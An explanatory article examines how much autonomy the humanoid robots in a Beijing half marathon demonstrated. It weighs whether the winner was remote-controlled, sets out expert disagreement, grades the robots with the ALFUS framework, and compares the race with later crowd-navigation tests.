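The organisers ranked the Qitian Dasheng robot in the autonomous category. If an operator had taken over, the judge following the robot could have reported it. Honor lists autonomous navigation among Lightning's features, but the remote-controlled Lightnings were the same model, so having the equipment does not prove that a particular robot used it throughout the race.

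Neither Honor nor the organisers appear to have published the winner's control log, a record of its radio traffic or the judge's notes. A complete control log would show whether each speed and direction command came from the navigation software or a remote controller. Video can show the robot's path, but that path could be the same under either kind of control.

A team had a reason to hide an operator, because being classified as remote-controlled would have added 10 minutes and 5 seconds to the winner's time of 50:26 and lost it the gold medal. But the team would have had to steer the robot at about 25 km/h without the judge noticing. None of the reports of the race accuses Honor of this. Only Semafor, which called the winning robot "telecontrolled" without citing a source, has claimed that an operator steered it.

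## What kind of autonomy the race tested

Experts disagreed about how much the autonomous robots had shown. The Bernstein analysts took the course as evidence that humanoid robots were rapidly improving at handling general environments. *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), an analysis by the market research firm IDC, treats the race as a test of whether robots can "operate reliably in complex, dynamic environments".

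Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told Scientific American that the race was a publicity stunt. He objected that the robots had a map of the route, that crews followed them, and that no robot had to be safe among people. His criticism draws on an argument he has made for nearly a decade. When a person runs a half marathon, we can infer a good deal about that person's balance, perception and resilience, and we wrongly infer the same about a machine that runs one.

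### A known route and a general environment

Bernstein and Brooks can both be partly right, because a "general environment" can mean varied ground or an unfamiliar place. A gait controller mostly reacts to the ground under the robot's feet and does not need the robot's position on the course. A robot that ran 21 km over slopes, manhole covers and changing surfaces would probably cope with similar ground in another city. Its navigation software probably relied on a map of these roads, and might not work at all without one. The race is therefore much better evidence that the robots can run on varied ground than that they can navigate unfamiliar places.

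IDC's word "reliably" is harder to defend, because more than half the teams failed to finish, even though the course was closed and most teams had rehearsed on it.

Brooks's comparison with people is also a little unfair, because human runners follow a marked road closed to traffic and serious ones study it beforehand. But a person who had never seen the course could still have run it, and the race did not show that an autonomous robot could have done the same.

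Brooks also said that nothing in the performance was useful for any application, which is too strong. A robot inspecting a fenced industrial site might follow the same route every night and meet almost nobody. *Autonomous athletes* (2026), an article in Beijing Review, reports that the maker of Tiangong Ultra lists long-distance inspection among the intended uses of its racing technology. However, a wheeled robot could often do that job more cheaply unless the route included stairs.

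Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University who trains two-legged robots to walk, took a position between these two. He told Scientific American that running a known route "does meet the definition of autonomy for that particular task", and compared it to early self-driving cars that could follow a lane. He called this **specialised autonomy**. The robot steers itself, but only for the task and conditions its makers prepared it for.

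The comparison slightly understates what the robots had to do, since they also had to pass slower machines and get round a traffic island, but Fern's main point holds. He would have found it scientifically interesting to put a robot down in a "brand-new location" and have it cross a crowded market, squeeze through tight areas and avoid hitting people, which no robot in the Beijing race attempted.

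Zhao Mingguo of Tsinghua University called the course a major test of agility. Agility is hard at speed because a robot running at 7 m/s has a seventh as much time to deal with each metre of road as it would at 1 m/s. This makes even a familiar course hard, but a robot could run it very well and still get lost in a street it had never seen.

### How much was hardware

Yanran Ding, who researches robotics at the University of Michigan, considered the race mainly a demonstration of hardware. Ding told Scientific American that motors could already power a short run, but that cooling becomes the bottleneck over a long one. Honor cooled its robot by circulating liquid through it. Ding also pointed to the fastest robots' large hip and knee motors and very light shins and feet. Lighter feet reduce the energy a runner loses with each step.

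The finishing times support Ding's view. The choice of robot seems to have mattered far more than whether software or an operator controlled it. The fastest remote-controlled Lightning beat the fastest autonomous one by 2 minutes and 7 seconds. The winning Lightning finished more than 24 minutes ahead of the Tiangong Ultra that took about 1 hour and 15 minutes, although both robots probably navigated by themselves.

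Zhou, by contrast, wrote that the real contest was in the software, because many teams used the same few robot models. That may be true among teams with the same robot. A model also usually comes with its maker's gait controller, so the 24 minutes cannot all be due to motors and cooling. But none of this suggests that navigation software decided the finishing order. Fern saw no scientific advance in the running and credited the improvement since 2025 to "good old-fashioned engineering and investment".

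### Grading the robots' autonomy

The race divided robots into two categories by who steered them, but autonomy involves more than steering. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, set out a scheme for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that rates a robot on its independence from people, the complexity of its mission and the complexity of its environment. They explain the need for all three scales with the example of a washing machine, which runs a whole cycle without help but which nobody would call highly autonomous.

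The table divides the question further.

| Question | Autonomous category | Remote-control category |
|---|---|---|
| Who steered? | Navigation software | An operator, usually in a vehicle |
| Was the route familiar? | Yes, to most teams | Yes, to most teams |
| What moving things did the robot have to avoid? | Robots, crews and carts | Robots, crews and carts |
| Who got it up after a fall? | The robot if it could, otherwise its crew | The robot if it could, otherwise its crew |
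| Who decided when it should stop? | Not public | Mainly the operator |

The categories differed most clearly in who steered. Huang and colleagues list seven levels at which a person can direct a robot, from assigning a whole mission at the top down to "route", "auto pilot" and "servo". They do not define each level in detail, but an autonomous robot that received its route in advance fits "route". A remote-controlled robot fits "auto pilot", because its operator set the speed and direction while the gait controller moved the joints. On this reading, even the difference in steering was modest, because the categories were next to each other near the bottom of the list.

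Another of their measures, the share of the mission during which people intervene, puts the categories at opposite ends. For a remote-controlled robot it was close to 100 percent. If a crew spent 30 seconds (an invented figure) lifting an autonomous robot that ran the winner's time, it was:

30 ÷ 3,026 ≈ 1 percent

But if the robot could not get up by itself, it would not have finished without that 1 percent. It also would not meet the strict definition of full autonomy quoted in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020), which requires a robot to perform its task "without human intervention" while adapting to its surroundings.

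Wai-keung Fung, a roboticist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, suggests in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that a more practical measure is how long a robot can work before someone has to step in. A robot that needs one lift every 50 minutes would need nine or ten in an eight-hour shift, so a buyer would have to pay someone to stay nearby.

The decision to stop is the least documented part of the race. At the finish line, an autonomous robot may have stopped because its planned path ended or because its crew sent a command, as operators did at the August Games. An emergency stop matters more, because a robot working alone among people has to recognise the danger and stop by itself. During the half marathon, a judge and crew followed each robot and could at least see when something had gone wrong.

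Huang and colleagues doubted that a single number could convey a robot's autonomy, and they left many of their scales unfinished. Their scheme still shows why the race is easy to overrate. An autonomous robot that stayed on its feet scored high on independence from people, but its mission was to follow one road in a largely prepared environment, so its profile was similar to the washing machine's, though less extreme.

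China has its own five-level standard for grading humanoid robot intelligence. The Chinese Institute of Electronics, one of the race's organisers, released it in 2025, and Tiangong Ultra's maker led the work, according to China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard released* (2025). The standard covers perception, decision-making, physical execution and collaboration, which includes safe interaction with people. The half marathon tested the first three to some degree, but its barriers removed most of the need for collaboration.

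### The same robot in a street market

If Honor sent a Lightning across an unmapped street market, the gait controller would still keep the robot upright, but the robot would have to walk slowly and stop and start many times. On a road, the controller needs only two commands, forward speed and rate of turn. It would need to accept a third in the market, because the robot might have to step sideways between two stalls.

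Localisation would change more, because the robot would have to build its map while walking, with shoppers blocking its lidar and moving between scans. Awnings could weaken the satellite signal. If the robot estimated its position only from its own movements, with the same error as the G1 that measured a 400 m lap as 377 m, it would be about 6 m out after 100 m, enough to miss a turning between stalls.

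The planner would also have fewer good options. Huang and colleagues propose measuring this as the number of choices open to a robot divided by the number of acceptable ones. Take a robot half a metre wide in the middle of a 3 m passage, choosing among 13 headings at 5-degree intervals, from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right. Over the next 6 m, only the five headings within 10 degrees of straight ahead keep it off the barriers:

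complexity in the passage = 13 ÷ 5 = 2.6

On a road 10 m wide, all 13 headings are clear and the figure is 1. If stalls and shoppers leave only one heading clear, the figure is 13. If they leave none clear, the figure is infinite and the robot has to wait.

In a market, the clear heading also keeps changing. A shopper might be 4 m ahead of the robot and 4 m to its left, walking to the right across its path. If both move at 1 m/s, they collide in four seconds. If the shopper stops at a stall after two seconds, the robot can carry straight on. With a shopper, unlike a fence, the planner has to estimate which will happen, and the shopper may react to the robot in the meantime.

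These encounters would come quickly. With one person for every 2 square metres, all walking towards the robot at 1 m/s, and a path 1.5 m wide:

people met per second = closing speed × path width × density = 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.5

The half marathon winner could have overtaken at most 101 robots from other teams, or one every 30 seconds on average, not counting repeat passes or support vehicles. The robot in the market would meet 45 people in 30 seconds.

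High speed, the robot's main achievement in Beijing, would be useless there. The distance it needs to stop is:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

If a robot starts braking after 0.3 seconds and slows at 2 m/s² (assumed figures), it can go no faster than about 1.5 m/s and still stop within 1 m when someone steps out from behind a stall.

Slowing a robot down makes a collision gentler but does little to make a fall safer. A 60 kg robot walking at 1 m/s has 30 joules of kinetic energy. If it topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.75 m, it releases about 440 joules. A wheeled robot can usually cut its power in an emergency and stay where it is, but a two-legged robot that does so may collapse onto a person nearby.

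Jonathan Hurst's company, Agility Robotics, has worked on this kind of problem in a simpler setting, the warehouse. Hurst told Scientific American that the company had spent much of the past two years getting its humanoid, Digit, to operate safely there. But he thought the critics were asking a lot of the Beijing robots, and compared those critics to people who saw the first cars and complained that they couldn't fly.

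### Later tests in unfamiliar and crowded places

*Autonomous athletes* reports that Tiangong Ultra used a map instead of lane lines at the August Games. The map made the robot a better specialist, but other events at the Games came closer to what Fern had in mind.

One was a firefighting drill at a fire station on 16 August. Each robot had 30 minutes to identify a hazardous substance, shut three valves and put out a real fire with an extinguisher. The organisers placed the substance and chose the valves at random, so teams could not rehearse the exact task. Notebookcheck's *Humanoids flop in first real firefighting drill at World Robot Games* (2026) reports that only three of the 12 teams competing that day completed every stage, and attributes many of the difficulties to rain, changing light and clutter. It is unclear whether all the robots worked without operators. The drill also tested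 the robots' hands, so the low success rate can't be attributed to navigation alone.

Football tested robots against opponents whose movements they could not know in advance. The under-19 event banned remote control once a match began, so the robots had to rely on their own cameras and software. Zhou Changjiu, vice president of the RoboCup Federation, which runs robot football tournaments, considered football a comprehensive test because it is dynamic and unpredictable. *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhou saw marathons as tests of battery endurance and energy management, which is close to Ding's view. But the other football players were robots, so collisions did not endanger people.

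Robots were also getting better at coping with falls. In the 400 m race, a Tiangong robot tripped over a fallen rival, kept its balance and finished, Sun and colleagues write. That took an impressive gait controller, although better navigation would have steered the robot round the obstacle. Guo Yijie, who leads development of the Tiangong running robots, said their training included getting up quickly after a fall (Zhang and Chen, 2026, *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*).

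Researchers have tested navigation in real crowds, mostly with non-humanoid robots. *HiCrowd* (2026), published two months before the half marathon, describes a robot that crossed part of a busy science museum 20 times during a holiday. It often had to get around about ten people, and it never hit anyone or froze. The researchers limited it to 1 m/s and let it navigate only while a supervisor held its handle. Twenty successful crossings are also too few to establish that it was safe. A robot that hit someone on one crossing in seven would still have about a 5 percent chance of making 20 crossings without hitting anyone.

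In *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026), a robot got through a crowded subway station and covered 109 m in a shopping mall, where it avoided a pedestrian who came out from a blind corner. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports a collision-free run among visitors at an indoor exhibition. The researchers concluded that they still needed broader field studies.

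Legs make autonomous navigation harder. *LiDAR-based Humanoid Navigation in Dynamic, Non-Convex Environments via Spatio-Temporal Safe Corridors* (2026) describes simulations in which the humanoid robot Digit had to reach a goal among walking people and obstacles, some of them moving. Most failures were falls rather than collisions, because the manoeuvres the software used to avoid obstacles pushed the robot towards the limits of its balance.

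Other outdoor contests have tested robots on unprepared ground, but without crowds. In *Autonomous and Nearly Unstoppable*, van der Hoeven reports that a Zhejiang University team won the ATEC2025 challenge in Hong Kong, held before the half marathon, with a system that completed its tasks on natural terrain without human intervention. The challenge's rules prohibited remote control. According to RoboticsTomorrow's *ATEC2026 Launches as the “Turing Test” for Embodied AI*, the organisers announced a 2026 edition with long tasks in "open, dynamic, and unstructured" places. They do not appear to have published its results.

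Makers' demonstrations go further than these tests but are weaker evidence. A November video shows the AGIBOT A3 Ultra, a Chinese humanoid, climbing stairs and squeezing sideways through narrow gaps. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot navigates complex terrain on the fly* (2026) describes the robot as autonomous but does not give the number of attempts. A maker can choose which take to publish. TechRepublic's *China's Robot Half Marathon Was More Than a Stunt* (2026) points out that a race makes failures hard to hide.

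The closest thing to Fern's market was a walk in New York on 3 December 2026. Futurist, a humanoid that the American company FF EAI Robotics sells for $89,000, walked along a packed Fifth Avenue without crashing into anyone, according to Japan Today's *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers*. The article does not mention whether the robot chose its own path, so someone may have steered it by remote control.
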